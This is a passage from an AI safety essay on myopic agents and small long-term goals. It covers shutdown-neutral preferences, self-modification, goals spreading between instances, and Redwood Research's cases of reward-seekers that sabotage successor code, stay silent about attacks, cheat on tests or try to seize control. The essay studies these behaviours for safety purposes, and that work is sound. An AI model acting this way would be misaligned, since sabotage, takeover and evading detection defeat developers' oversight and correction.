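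Often neither action is better at every length. Under some further conditions, Thornley derives a fuller rule in which the agent adds up an action's utilities across the lengths, on scales its designers can set, and ignores how the action changes the probability of each length. The agent then behaves as if it were certain that it cannot affect when it is shut down.

Leaving some options unranked can make an agent reckless. Suppose an honest deal brings 40 stamps and a 1% chance of shutdown tonight, theft brings 41 stamps and a 99% chance, and an agent that survives gets 40 more stamps tomorrow. The agent steals, because theft brings one more stamp whether or not it is shut down tonight. Thornley replies that developers can still shut such an agent down and retrain it. The argument that the agent will allow shutdown also assumes that resisting would use some resources. If resisting uses none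 and changes nothing else, the agent has no reason to prefer allowing shutdown, and it may choose at random.

### The money pump

The usual objection to incomplete preferences is that other people can exploit an agent that has them. Suppose an agent owns the seaside holiday with breakfast. Someone offers to swap it for the mountains, and since the agent doesn't rank the two, it might agree. The same person then offers to swap the mountains for the seaside without breakfast, and the agent might agree again. It has then given up the breakfast for nothing. If it accepts each swap with probability one half, this happens a quarter of the time. An agent that foresees such losses may have a reason to fill in its missing preferences, and those might include a preference about shutdown.

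Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, such as refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. It may swap the breakfast holiday for the mountains, but it will not then accept the seaside without breakfast. Some philosophers consider this irrational because the agent's choice between two options depends on what happened earlier, which the Memorylessness axiom also forbids. Thornley answers that designers need the agent to be able to follow such a plan, and that it matters little whether philosophers would call it rational. That seems right for an agent that has learned this habit in training, though it leaves open whether the habit would last.

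A second reply is that the money pump may rarely apply. A competent agent gives every length of life some probability under every action, and the fuller choice rule ranks all such actions. The unranked pairs affect how the agent weighs its options, but it would rarely have to choose directly between the two members of a pair.

### From shutdown to a weight on the future

A POST agent is not myopic. Suppose it may live for one episode or two, and it faces the original button. Pressing yields 1 in a one-episode life and −9 in a two-episode life, while refraining yields 0 in either case, so neither action is better at both lengths. If the two lengths have equal scales, pressing totals −8 and the agent refrains. It is neutral about how long it lives, but it still gives up a present gain for a later one. Nothing in the rule stops it from hiding a bad goal for the same reason.

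To use this idea for myopia, we would have to change which options the agent leaves unranked. It could rank two options by present payoff if they lead to the same later outcome, and leave them unranked if they lead to different ones. In the button example, the agent would then compare pressing with not pressing separately for each possible later outcome. Pressing yields 1 more now whether or not the agent loses 10 in the next episode, so the agent presses, however large the later loss and however much more likely pressing makes it. If the reward for pressing falls to zero, the agent chooses at random.

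This version would also cancel a residual weight. Suppose training leaves the agent with a weight ε on future value. For a given later outcome f, every action then scores its present payoff plus εF(f). The second term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the comparison, however large ε or the stakes are and whether or not the actions tie. A residual weight can influence an ordinary agent because the agent's actions change the probabilities of later outcomes, and this rule ignores those changes.

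The weak point is then the rule itself, because training noise might leave an agent that mostly follows it but gives a small weight λ to ordinary expected value. At a tie, the actions' scores would then differ by λε times the difference in expected future value, and an agent that always took the higher score would always choose the better future. The agent is safer if it keeps choosing at random. Under Thornley's definition, it lacks a preference whether it picks an option 50% of the time or 52%, so training only has to bring the probability within a range, not to an exact value. But a steady lean of two percentage points towards the better future can still add up over a million decisions.

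An agent that leaves later outcomes unranked may also be harder to train. Developers can observe when an episode ends, so they can reward an agent for varying the length of its life. Later outcomes don't fall into such clear groups, and those that matter most for deception come after training, when developers can no longer check that the agent leaves them unranked.

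## Whether a small weight grows when the agent can change itself

The calculations so far assume that the agent's weight on the future is fixed. But a capable AI system might change that weight by editing its own code, training its replacement or leaving notes for later copies. A weight too small to matter today could then become large, if today's agent has some reason to want a more patient successor. The successor is whatever acts next, which may be a new system or the same system one step later.

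### Indifference to the successor

A stamp collector that wants stamps next year has a reason to make sure it still wants them then. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) formalizes this argument. It proves that a self-modifying agent will not choose to change its utility function or its discounting, assuming it changes itself only when the change is strictly better by its present standards.

That assumption is mild for an agent with long-term goals, but the argument depends entirely on it when the agent is exactly myopic. Such an agent gets the same present payoff whether its successor is myopic, patient or has some unrelated goal, so it has no reason to protect or remove its myopia.

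If the agent breaks this tie at random, its myopia may not last. Suppose that at each step a myopic agent has an even chance of staying myopic or becoming patient. The change goes only one way, because a patient agent has a reason to stay patient. After seven steps, the chance that the agent is still myopic is below 1%.

In practice, rewriting oneself takes effort, and an exactly myopic agent will not spend a second on it if that second could earn a present reward. For the same reason, it will not spend a second checking whether someone has tampered with its successor. But it will accept any change to its successor that brings a present gain. If a dealer offers the collector one stamp today to make tomorrow's version patient, the collector accepts, so someone with long-term plans could gain influence over the successor by offering very little.

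*Open Problems with Myopia* lists desirable properties beyond indifference, including that an agent never bargains with agents at other times and never becomes or builds an agent that does. According to the paper, agents that count only what their own actions cause may fail this last condition, because they do worse on some problems than agents that accept such bargains, and so have a reason to change. An agent with zero weight on the future has that reason only if the benefit arrives in the present episode.

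### Present aims and later stages

The philosopher Derek Parfit's present-aim theory helps state the agent's position precisely. On this theory, people have most reason to do whatever best achieves their present aims. Parfit contrasted it with the self-interest theory, on which people have most reason to do what is best for them over their whole lives. *Parfit's P* notes that the present-aim theory is a class of theories.

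Acting on present aims does not make an agent myopic, because a present aim can concern the distant future, as when a thirty-year-old wants to be comfortable at eighty. An exactly myopic agent acts on present aims that all concern the present step. An agent with a residual weight also acts on its present aims, but a small part of what it wants now concerns later steps. Neither agent gives any weight to its successor's aims for their own sake.

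The philosopher Brian Hedden separates the stages of a life even more sharply. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden compares a physicist who keeps changing his mind about quantum mechanics in a single day with a conference of physicists who disagree. Only the fickle physicist seems irrational. Hedden argues that this is because the physicists at the conference have different evidence, while the fickle physicist's evidence stays the same all day, and not because he is one person. Hedden concludes that one's past and future stages have the same standing as other people in determining what one ought to believe. On this view, in the terms of *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, all basic requirements of rationality are synchronic, meaning that they concern how things ought to be at a time, and none are diachronic, or about how things ought to be across time.

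That paper is about beliefs, but Hedden's later book extends the view to preferences. As Lenman explains in *Reasons without Humans* (2017), the book rejects the principle that a rational person's most basic preferences never change. Lenman illustrates the worry with a Russian nobleman who gives generously to liberal causes when young and to conservative causes when old. The gifts cancel out, so he would have achieved as much by keeping his money. Hedden answers that rationality constrains each act but not the sequence of acts. Lenman replies that practical reason aims at making the world go well over a long time, which is hard to capture in a theory that considers only individual moments.

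Whether an earlier stage can prevent the sequence matters more for predicting an AI system than whether the sequence is irrational. The young nobleman could put his money in a trust that his older self cannot redirect. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni accepts that an earlier stage may bind a later one in this way if it cares about the result and has the means. But an intention alone does not bind the later stage, which has no duty to carry out the plan.

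An AI system that can edit its successor can change how much weight the successor puts on the future. An exactly myopic system doesn't care about the result, but a system with a residual weight on the future does, and the successor it wants depends on how that weight changes with delay.

### Which weights an agent would keep

Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) ask which ways of weighting the future avoid such changes of plan. If the weight on a reward depends only on how far away it is, then only geometric discounting, with the same γ at every step, is time-consistent in this sense. The economist Robert Strotz had reached this result for continuous time in 1955.

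Let w₀, w₁ and w₂ be the weights on rewards zero, one and two steps away. Today's agent compares a reward tomorrow with a reward the day after by the ratio w₂/w₁. Tomorrow those rewards are zero and one step away, so the agent compares them by w₁/w₀. If the two ratios differ, today's agent and tomorrow's agent rank some pairs of rewards differently. They always agree only if all such ratios equal the same number γ, which makes the weights proportional to 1, γ, γ² and so on.

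At exact myopia, w₁ and w₂ are both zero, so the ratio w₂/w₁ is undefined and the agent fails Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency. This failure is harmless in itself, because today's agent has no preferences about tomorrow that could conflict with those of tomorrow's agent. At any positive γ, today's agent does have preferences about tomorrow, and tomorrow's agent shares them. The agent's attitude to its successor therefore jumps at γ = 0, from indifference to wanting a successor with the same γ. If the weight is geometric, this jump helps the designer, because it gives the agent a reason to keep γ unchanged.

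Other weights give the agent a reason to change its successor, but not always to make it more patient. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that values rewards at the present step and the next one equally and ignores all later rewards. It can stop at the first step for a reward of 1/2, at the second for 2/3, at the third for 3/4, and so on. At every step it prefers to stop one step later, so it never stops, and it gets no reward. If the agent at the first step could choose its successor's values, it would benefit from making the successor exactly myopic, because a myopic successor would stop at the second step and take the 2/3.

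An agent that counts every step equally until a fixed date, and nothing afterwards, is time-consistent because the date doesn't move. The stamp collector that cares only about today's total is like this within a single day. It ranks the ways of spending the evening in the same order at noon and at five o'clock.

### A successor that can wait

Suppose an agent's successor will choose between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 3 one step later. Today's agent acts one step before the successor, so for it the rewards are one and two steps away.

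If γ is 0.01 at every step, the successor values waiting at 0.01 · 3 = 0.03, so it takes the reward of 1. Today's agent values the successor taking the 1 at 0.01 · 1 = 0.01 and the successor waiting at 0.01² · 3 = 0.0003. It therefore agrees with the successor's choice and would lose 0.0097 by making the successor patient.

Now suppose each agent puts a weight of 0.01 on every later step, however distant. The successor still values waiting at 0.03 and takes the 1. But today's agent values the successor's taking the 1 at 0.01 and its waiting at 0.03, so today's agent gains 0.02 by making the successor patient.

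| Weight on later steps | Value today if the successor takes 1 | Value today if it waits for 3 | Successor that today's agent wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | No preference |
| γ = 0.01 at every step | 0.01 | 0.0003 | Impatient |
| 0.01 on the next step, about 0.005 on the one after | 0.01 | About 0.015 | Patient |
| 0.01 on every later step | 0.01 | 0.03 | Patient |

The third row is a hyperbolic weight. It also leads today's agent to want a patient successor, but the gain is only about 0.005.

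With the equal weights of the last row, an agent that expects 1,000 successors to each face this choice once gains 20 by making them all patient. It would therefore give up as much as 20 in present payoff to do so, even though its weight on any later step is only 0.01. If the first successor is patient and passes its patience on, the agent needs to make only one edit.

This edit also makes the weight much larger. Today's agent counts the next step and all the steps after it equally, at 0.01 each, so its ideal successor counts them equally too. The successor therefore gives later steps a weight of 1 relative to its own present step, which is 100 times the original weight. The ideal successor would be the same if today's agent had started with a weight of one in a million. A smaller weight reduces only how much present payoff the agent will give up for the change. At one in a million, it would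 take 500,000 successors to justify giving up one unit of present payoff, but one successor is enough if the change doesn't reduce today's payoff.

Lattimore and Hutter also prove that nearly consistent weights cause little loss. Judged by the first agent's standards, the loss from later changes of plan is at most the sum of the differences between the weights used at different times, plus an arbitrarily small remainder. Rounding errors in a geometric discount factor therefore cannot cause a large loss. But a weight of 0.01 on every later step is far from consistent, because today's agent weights the next two steps equally, while its successor weights the first of them 100 times as heavily as the second.

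### What happens to caps and strict rankings

Capping the future's contribution limits how much present payoff the agent will give up to change its successor. If the cap is 100 and the weight is 0.01, it will give up at most 1, even for a billion patient successors. Today's agent wants future value only up to 100, so its ideal successor pursues the same capped total. That successor has no special concern for its own present, because today's agent regards that present as one later step among many.

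A strict ranking of the present above the future does worse here. Suppose the agent ranks today's stamps first and uses the total from all later days only to break ties. It will not give up a single stamp today to change its successor. But if it can leave a note or change a setting without losing any of today's stamps, it will make its successor maximise the total from all later days, without putting the successor's own present first. That one change removes the ranking that protected the designer against large future stakes.

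An agent that ranks each day above all later days has no reason to make that edit, because its preferences stay the same from one day to the next.

### What the bounds for imperfect agents say

A real agent may want to keep its discount factor but still make mistakes in choosing its successor. In the standard model of this choice, from *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), the agent picks two things at each step: an action that affects the world and the policy that will act at the next step. The ability to self-modify is harmless for an agent that optimises perfectly and judges each option by its current goal.

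Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, measure how much value a flawed self-modifying agent loses from a given step onwards, compared with the best it could do from there. If the agent optimises perfectly but uses the wrong discount factor, the possible loss is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. The error does not build up because the agent keeps choosing successors that are best by its slightly wrong standard.

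The paper works this out only for agents that are more impatient than their designers intended. A residual weight is the reverse case, since the designers wanted γ = 0 and got something larger. According to the paper, the same method would cover this case. The theorems about small discount factors also give a direct answer, because they bound how much present payoff the agent sacrifices. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent at γ = 0.01 gives up at most 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, in present payoff at any step. If it optimises perfectly, this stays true however often it modifies itself. The bound depends on geometric discounting, so it does not apply to a weight spread equally over all later steps.

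Occasional wrong actions are more dangerous. Suppose the agent's first choice can fall short of the best by at most e in discounted value. Tětek and colleagues prove that by step t the expected loss can be as large as

min(e/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

where 1/(1 − γ) is everything the agent could have gained. They show that some agents come within a factor of γ of this bound. The reason is that a loss at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) times as much today, so an agent that tolerates a small error now also tolerates a much larger one later. Their example is a chain of policies, each of which hands control to the next. All of them act well up to a certain step and badly ever after, and the failure comes late enough to cost almost nothing today.

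This can happen faster when the agent is more impatient. With e = 0.01, the possible loss reaches its maximum at step 67 when γ = 0.9, but reaches 99% of its maximum at step 2 when γ = 0.01. This nearly myopic agent values its whole future at no more than 0.0101 in present payoff, so an error of 0.01 is almost enough to make it accept a worthless successor.

This weakens the reassuring result about geometric weights. An agent at γ = 0.01 only slightly prefers an impatient successor, so a small bribe or a small mistake can outweigh the preference. The agent cares too little about the future to keep its weight on the future from changing.

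These are worst cases, however. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time, and that no human can correct the result. They do not expect every flawed agent to do this badly. The bound also doesn't specify the direction of the change. A careless agent might build a more patient successor, a less patient one or one that does nothing useful. A small weight on the future could therefore grow, but these results don't show that growth is more likely than decline.

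### Why long-term goals might win on reflection

Redwood Research argues that a small long-term goal in a mostly myopic system is "somewhat likely to win out upon reflection". If the system reconsiders its goals from time to time, a goal about the next century gives it a reason to influence which goals it will have later, while a goal such as getting reward now does not.

Redwood also expects concepts like reward to hold up poorly under reflection. Once nobody is training the system, it may be unclear what "reward on the current episode" refers to, and even less clear if the system could take control of its own reward process. Reflection could then replace the goal even if no long-term goal competed with it. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* similarly thinks it is hard to guarantee that an agent will never modify itself to stop being myopic, because long-term values seem likely to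 win after enough reasoning.

An obvious reply is that an agent that wants results now has no reason to become patient, because a patient successor would give up some of those results. Steep discounting is part of what the agent wants, so by its own standards even a clever agent has nothing to cure, unlike a person who sees their weakness of will as a handicap.

Whether this reply works depends on how the weight is spread over later steps. It works if the weight shrinks geometrically, and Redwood itself notes that under exponential discounting the agent at each step is content to hand control to its successor. It also works for exact myopia, though an exactly myopic agent also has no reason to stay impatient. It fails if the weight is equal across later steps, because today's agent wants its own results now but wants its successors to wait. Redwood is describing a separate long-term goal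 alongside a short-term one, which is closer to this last case. The reply would be much stronger if the residual weight came instead from a discount factor that the system learned in training.

Redwood adds the qualification that changing what a system wants also has near-term effects, so a long-term goal may not be the only one that bears on whether the system makes the change. For instance, a system might have a rule against becoming misaligned with its developers, and that rule would count against the change immediately.

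Gillen argues more generally, in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, that a partly long-term agent is unstable. Someone who ignores free money every Tuesday, because they don't care about money that day, will be annoyed on Wednesday and try to correct the habit. On Tuesday they have no matching wish to stop caring on Wednesdays. Gillen thinks that competent research requires at least some long-term goals, so useful systems would sometimes be in the position of the person on Wednesday. This seems right for a system that switches between the two states. It applies less clearly to a system whose weight on the future is always small, since the future never comes first for that system.

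### Drift without a decision

The weight could also grow without the agent ever choosing a successor. With the original button, it could drift from 0 to 0.09 over many small updates, and an agent that cares only about the present episode has no reason to resist. A weight in this range is harmless because it doesn't change what the agent does, but for the same reason, developers who watch only whether the agent presses the button won't notice the weight growing.

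A system that seeks reward may be especially prone to this kind of drift. Wanting reward in this episode and wanting it in later ones are very similar goals, so a small change in what the system counts as its own reward could turn one into the other. The system's notes to later copies might cause this change without anyone intending it.

But random drift is as likely to lower the weight as to raise it. Steady growth needs some push towards patience, and continued training may push the other way. Suppose developers reward a model in a separate episode for reporting its own earlier cheating. A model that cares about reward across episodes may keep quiet to protect its methods, and so score lower. Training would then reduce its concern for other episodes, unless the model learned to hide that concern. This pressure is missing in settings where episodes never affect each other.

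### Spread between instances

Developers usually run many copies of a model at once. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes how a long-term goal might spread between these copies after training. One copy might start to pursue an ambitious goal by chance, because someone gave it a very ambitious task, or because it covered up a mistake and then had to hide the cover-up. Many ambitious goals are easier to achieve with more workers, so that copy would have a reason to recruit others. It could do this through memory files, workplace chat channels, shared code or training that continues during use.

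Such a goal might need to arise only once, because myopic instances have no comparable reason to convert others. Suppose 1 of 10,000 instances has a long-term goal, and each affected instance has a 10% chance of converting another in each round. After 49 rounds, about 100 instances have the goal on average. If auditors also find and restore 15% of the affected instances at the end of each round, the expected number falls by 6.5% per round and the goal tends to die out.

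The real rates are unknown. As an example of spread, Redwood cites a period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X. This is some evidence that a trait can spread through text that instances share. It is much weaker evidence about long-term goals, because the trait may not have given any instance a reason to pass it on.

The argument also requires a lasting channel for what an instance concludes on reflection. If every conversation starts from the same trained weights and leaves no record, those conclusions disappear when the conversation ends. The developers then keep the system myopic, even though the system itself has no reason to stay that way. Redwood therefore recommends limiting channels between instances that humans cannot read, using monitors without memory, and auditing systems both before release and throughout their use. It also proposes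 a variation on the usual safety test, in which a team of human adversaries controls everything the AI system does and tries to cause a disaster. In the new version, the team controls only a small share of the system's actions, perhaps chosen at random, and must cause a failure elsewhere by spreading its goal to the remaining instances.

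## Case analyses of mostly myopic AI systems with a small long-term goal

A reward-seeker is an AI system that tries to get a high score from whatever process grades it, even when the score departs from what its developers wanted. For instance, if a program has to pass five tests, a reward-seeker might copy the five expected answers into the program instead of solving the problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that pursue the score for its own sake from systems that pursue it for some further purpose, such as avoiding retraining. A system that pursues only the score, and only in the present episode, is an exactly myopic agent whose present payoff is the episode's reward.

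Researchers took an interest in such systems in 2026 partly because existing models had begun to resemble them. Redwood Research notes that current systems write expected answers into their code, train on test data and play down problems in their work, and Højmark and colleagues found that an OpenAI model tended to side with its grader more as training went on. There is also a theoretical reason, which is that wanting reward is one simple goal that works in every training task. A system with a long-term goal can earn just as much reward, but it also has to keep checking that reward still serves the goal. During training it always does, so the check never changes the system's behavior, and Redwood Research suggests that the machinery for it may wither.

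This argument favours a mostly myopic system, but not necessarily an exactly myopic one. In *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research examines when a small long-term goal would change what a reward-seeker does, which depends on how much reward the system would have to give up.

### A large offer

The first case is what Mallen calls an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer the system a large reward for exposing its misalignment. They put the system in an isolated container, give it full control of its own training there, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker should do so even if it expects to lose its chance of deployment.

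Suppose the system also has a small long-term goal and scores each action as 0.99P + 0.01F, where P is its reward in this episode, F is how far the action advances the long-term goal, and both run from 0 to 1. This is the two-term model with ε at about 0.01. If the system behaves well in the container, it gets an ordinary reward of 0.6 and keeps all its long-term prospects, for a score of 0.604. If it takes the offer, it gets a reward of 1 and loses those prospects, for a score of 0.99. The second score is higher, so the system takes the offer, as Redwood Research expects.

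The result depends on F having an upper limit, since a tiny weight on an unbounded goal could still outbid the offer.

The system also has to believe the offer. Suppose it thinks the developers are honest with probability q and will otherwise step in and give it nothing. A pure reward-seeker then accepts if q is above 0.6, and the system with the small long-term goal accepts if q is above about 0.61. The goal changes the decision only in the narrow range between those values, so a refusal is much more likely to come from distrust than from a hidden long-term plan. Redwood warns that training against the results of such tests may teach the system not to believe developers. A system that mainly wants developers to deploy it, which Redwood calls an influence-seeker, would also refuse, even if it cared about nothing beyond that deployment.

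### Sabotage that costs almost nothing

Early undermining, sabotage whose benefits appear only in later models, is far more sensitive to a small weight on the future. A system writing training code for its successor might have two versions that both pass review, one of which contains a flaw that a later system could exploit. A pure reward-seeker has no reason to prefer or avoid the flawed version.

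If including the flaw has a 0.1% chance of making the system lose its whole reward, it lowers the reward term by 0.00099. Declining the honest test would have lowered that term by 0.396, or 400 times as much. The long-term goal was too weak to make the system decline that offer, but it can make the system include the flaw if doing so advances the goal by more than about a tenth of its maximum. Redwood Research thinks that a small long-term motive might similarly lead a system that checks the work of its own copies to stay silent about an attack that it expects developers to miss.

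Redwood also considers what the system does when it thinks training is over. Some reward-seekers might always act as if they were in training, however strong the evidence against it. Others might care about reward only in proportion to their confidence that they are in training. If a system of the second type has the weights above and thinks there is a 0.1% chance it is still in training, its reward weight falls from 0.99 to 0.00099. The long-term weight of 0.01 is then about ten times larger, so even a large gap in reward no longer protects against the long-term goal.

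Training should favour reward-seekers that always act as if they were in training, because the others will put in less effort whenever they wrongly conclude that training has ended. But it will favour them only weakly if the system is rarely confident during training that training has ended. Even a small weight on the future can affect early undermining in both types of system, because undermining gives up so little reward to begin with.

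### Satisfying the cheap goal

Satiation removes the gap in reward in a different way. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, which Mallen published in March 2026, explains the idea by analogy with hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but someone who has eaten can attend to other things. The paper proposes that developers find out which cheap things a system wants, such as a high score, and provide them on every task unless they catch it behaving dangerously.

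Its main illustration uses Alex, an AI system in a takeover story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In Mallen's version, developers find that Alex would not trade a guaranteed reward of 1 for any option with more than a 1% chance of 0. They then give Alex a reward of 1 at the end of each task, plus a small bonus for good work. The developers give up little by doing this, because Alex wants them to compute a training update from the reward but doesn't care whether they deploy the updated model. If Alex has no other unwanted goals, it will try to seize control only when it is more than 99% sure of succeeding. That threshold is lower if Alex doubts that the developers will give the reward. If Alex is 90% confident that they will, the threshold falls to 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%.

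Satiation should also make Alex harder to bribe. Without it, a more ambitious system could promise Alex reward for helping with a takeover, and the promise would be credible because providing reward takes so few resources.

The proposal becomes risky if the system has a second, more ambitious goal. Mallen's simplified example is a system that is 90% cheaply satisfied and 10% ambitiously misaligned. In the two-term model, we can write its score as 0.9P + 0.1F. It can put all its effort into its task or divert some of it to gaining long-term influence:

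| | Reward (P) | Long-term goal (F) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before satiation, all effort on the task | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Before satiation, some effort diverted | 0.6 | 1 | 0.64 |
| After satiation, all effort on the task | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| After satiation, some effort diverted | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Before satiation, diverting effort lowers the system's score by 0.18 through lost reward and raises it by only 0.1, so the system works on the task. Once the developers guarantee full reward, the first goal adds 0.9 to the score of both actions, so the second goal determines the choice even though its weight hasn't changed. Redwood Research writes that satiation "essentially makes it 100% ambitiously misaligned". An ambitious share of one in a million would lead to the same choice, because the two actions now tie exactly on reward. Mallen credits a colleague with comparing this to a government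 that feeds people who fundamentally oppose it, which also gives them more time to organise a rebellion.

The bonus for good work restores a small difference in reward between full and diverted effort. If the bonus makes up the last 0.05 of the reward, full effort earns 0.99 and diverted effort 0.98. That difference is too small to keep a goal with a 10% share from diverting effort, but it is enough for a goal with a share just under 1%. Redwood suggests that developers might drop the bonus when a system's remaining motives are mostly helpful, because the quality of its work would then no longer depend on what they can check. In this model, dropping the bonus would also mean that diverting effort no longer reduces the reward, so even the tiniest ambitious goal would be enough to divert it.

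Satiation can also happen unintentionally. A footnote to the January essay describes an influence-seeker that has passed inspection, been deployed, and faces no further training. It has to keep performing well, but it can't gain much more influence in the near term. According to Redwood Research, its previously small regard for longer-term influence might then matter more, and it might try to take control of the data centre or the company to make its position permanent.

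### The price of a 1% chance of being caught

The developers' guarantee lets them stop paying if they catch the system undermining them, so the actions in the last two rows of the table tie only if they carry the same risk of getting caught. Mallen therefore qualifies the 90/10 example by saying that the satisfied part of the system still cares a lot about not getting caught, which makes the whole system much more cautious than a truly ambitious one. Anders Woodruff, who works with Mallen on related proposals, similarly argues that a model motivated mainly by reward has a reason not to attempt a takeover, because the attempt would endanger its reward.

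How much restraint this provides depends on the numbers. Let diverting effort carry a 1% chance of being caught, and let being caught reduce both P and F to zero. Working on the task still scores 0.9. Diverting effort scores

0.99 × (0.9 + 0.1F) = 0.891 + 0.099F.

The 1% risk lowers the system's expected reward by 0.009, so diverting effort is worthwhile only if F is above about 0.09. The system would not take this risk to achieve a twentieth of its long-term goal, but it would to achieve a tenth. To achieve the whole goal, it would accept any risk below 10%.

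If a system puts weight ε on its long-term goal and 1 − ε on reward, the same calculation shows that it will accept a probability p of being caught, in exchange for a chance at its whole long-term goal, only if p is less than ε. If ε is one in a thousand, a 1% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. A wholly ambitious system (ε = 1) that expected no better opportunity would accept any risk short of certainty.

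Even after satiation, a chance of detection makes small weights on the long-term goal safe again, but only up to the size of that chance. If the system thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance of being caught, a long-term goal with more than a one-in-a-million share of the weight is enough to make it undermine the developers. Detection deters early undermining least, because the evidence may surface only after the developers have delivered the reward.

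Redwood Research makes the proposal conditional on a system's remaining misaligned motives not coming close to outweighing the risk of getting caught. To check this, developers would need to know how strong those motives are and how likely the system thinks it is to be caught. An overconfident system might take the risk even when the odds are against it.

### A small benevolent weight

The same arithmetic applies if the small goal is a good one. Redwood Research points out that a reward-seeker with slight virtue could behave better in the same situations where a slight desire for power would make it behave worse. Once it believed it was outside training and nobody was about to modify it, it might do more careful safety research than a pure reward-seeker would. In the table, F could stand for the quality of work that nobody can check. The satisfied system would then do the careful work, whereas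 an exactly myopic system would have no reason to.

This is the main hope behind satiation. Mallen imagines a system that is mostly helpful but cheats because it wants a high score. Guaranteeing the score would remove its reason to cheat and leave only the helpfulness.

A system could also have both kinds of leftover goal. Let its score be 0.9P + 0.06H + 0.04F, where P measures reward, H measures real helpfulness and F measures power. After satiation, if one action is fully helpful and the other gains full power, the system chooses to help, because 0.06 is more than 0.04. It no longer matters that both weights are small next to the weight on reward. But if two actions are equally helpful, the system chooses the one that gains it more power. For example, it might repair a program in whichever of two equally good ways leaves it with extra access. The benevolent goal prevents this only if it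 also penalizes the access itself.

Redwood Research notes that the threat of being caught favours the benevolent goal, because developers are more likely to treat a grab for power as subversion than to treat an act of help that way. If the two leftover goals each have a weight of 0.05, the helpful action scores 0.95. If the power-seeking action carries a 1% chance of being caught, it scores 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94.

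Whether training leaves any good motives behind is uncertain. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) proposes deliberately giving models a harmless desire for a high score, in the hope that cheating in training will strengthen this desire rather than something worse. But the desire for a high score might displace the good motives. A reward-seeker may also never acquire the values that training is meant to teach, because it already behaves well in that training to earn a high score. The essay gives some reasons for optimism, including that deeply instilled motives might survive if nothing in training selects against them. A small ambitious goal could survive for the same reason, so the benevolent reply shows that a residual weight need not be harmful but gives no reason to expect a good one.

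### Idealised systems and trained ones

These cases all concern systems that score each action by a fixed weighted sum of their goals and choose the action with the highest score. The analyses explain which situations are sensitive to a small long-term goal and why, but they cannot establish whether any trained model has such a goal, how large its weight is, or whether real models combine goals this way. However, Redwood Research expects much of its analysis to hold when the motives are less pure.

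Even "90% cheaply satisfied and 10% ambitious" can be read in more than one way. In the table, both goals are present in every decision, so once the first is satisfied, the second guides every decision. A model might instead seek reward in 90% of situations and pursue ambitious aims in the other 10%. Satisfying its desire for reward would then not change its behaviour in that 10% or make it ambitious in the rest. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying with the kind of input a model receives, which makes this second reading at least plausible.

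If nothing else competes for its effort, an idealised reward-seeker should work as hard for a tiny bonus as for the whole reward. Redwood thinks a real model might try less hard for the bonus, perhaps because reward was what kept it trying after its code had failed ten times. Mallen argues that this would be mildly reassuring, since a model that isn't ruthless about a small bonus may not be ruthless in pursuing a takeover either.

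*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”*, from May 2026, provides some early experimental evidence on satiation. The experimenters first trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, on documents about a fictional assistant with a satisfiable desire for a high score, and on 200 examples of that assistant reasoning its way to a cheat. They then trained the model on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so honest solutions always failed and it could earn reward only by cheating. During this training, they told the model in the prompt that its desire was unmet. When they later told it that the desire was satisfied, it cheated on about 10% of new problems. When trained without the 200 examples, it cheated on about 100% of them.

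Satiation therefore worked only in a model that had first learned to connect its cheating with its desire for a score. In the other model, cheating may have become a habit that no longer served any goal, so a guaranteed score would not reduce it. The experimenters note that their examples used the same kind of cheating as the later training, which makes the test easier than a realistic one. When its desire was unmet, the model also cheated on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest solution would have earned full marks, so it had not quite learned the intended motive. The experiment did not include a long-term goal, so it does not show whether satiation would let such a goal control the model's behavior.

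Much simpler agents can fail to move on to their second goal. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, to train agents on two tasks while also rewarding them with a signal for relieving simulated needs. The total reward from this signal was provably capped, and solving the task was the best policy in every setting the researchers checked. Yet in both tasks, the trained agents ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved. They went back to solving it only when the researchers added a modest penalty for resetting the signal.

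## What training and experiments can show about a weight near zero

Real systems can face these problems only if training leaves a small weight on the future. One argument that it must is based on probability.

### The chance of hitting exactly zero

Suppose noise in training makes the final weight a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The probability of drawing exactly zero is zero, because the curve spreads its probability over a continuous range of numbers, but the probability of landing within 0.001 of zero is about 8%.

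The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to every exact property. Under the same kind of noise, a system has no chance of ending up with a discount factor of exactly 0.99, or with exactly zero weight on the number of vowels in its answers. A developer who aimed instead for a system that wants exactly what its users want would be just as certain to miss. So the argument is no reason to think myopia is harder to reach than the alternatives. Myopia is a special case only if a small miss matters more for it, which depends on whether actions tie on immediate reward and how much is at stake in the future.

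The argument also assumes a continuous distribution, and some training methods produce exact zeros. A penalty on the absolute size of a parameter can hold it at zero, as a penalty of that form held the dial. Many neural networks also contain units that output exactly zero whenever their input is negative. If concern for the future had to pass through such a unit, and its input was −0.5, noise of around 0.01 would leave the output at zero. (Very large future stakes might still push the input above zero, so this zero would hold only for stakes up to some size.)

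### Nothing for the noise to change

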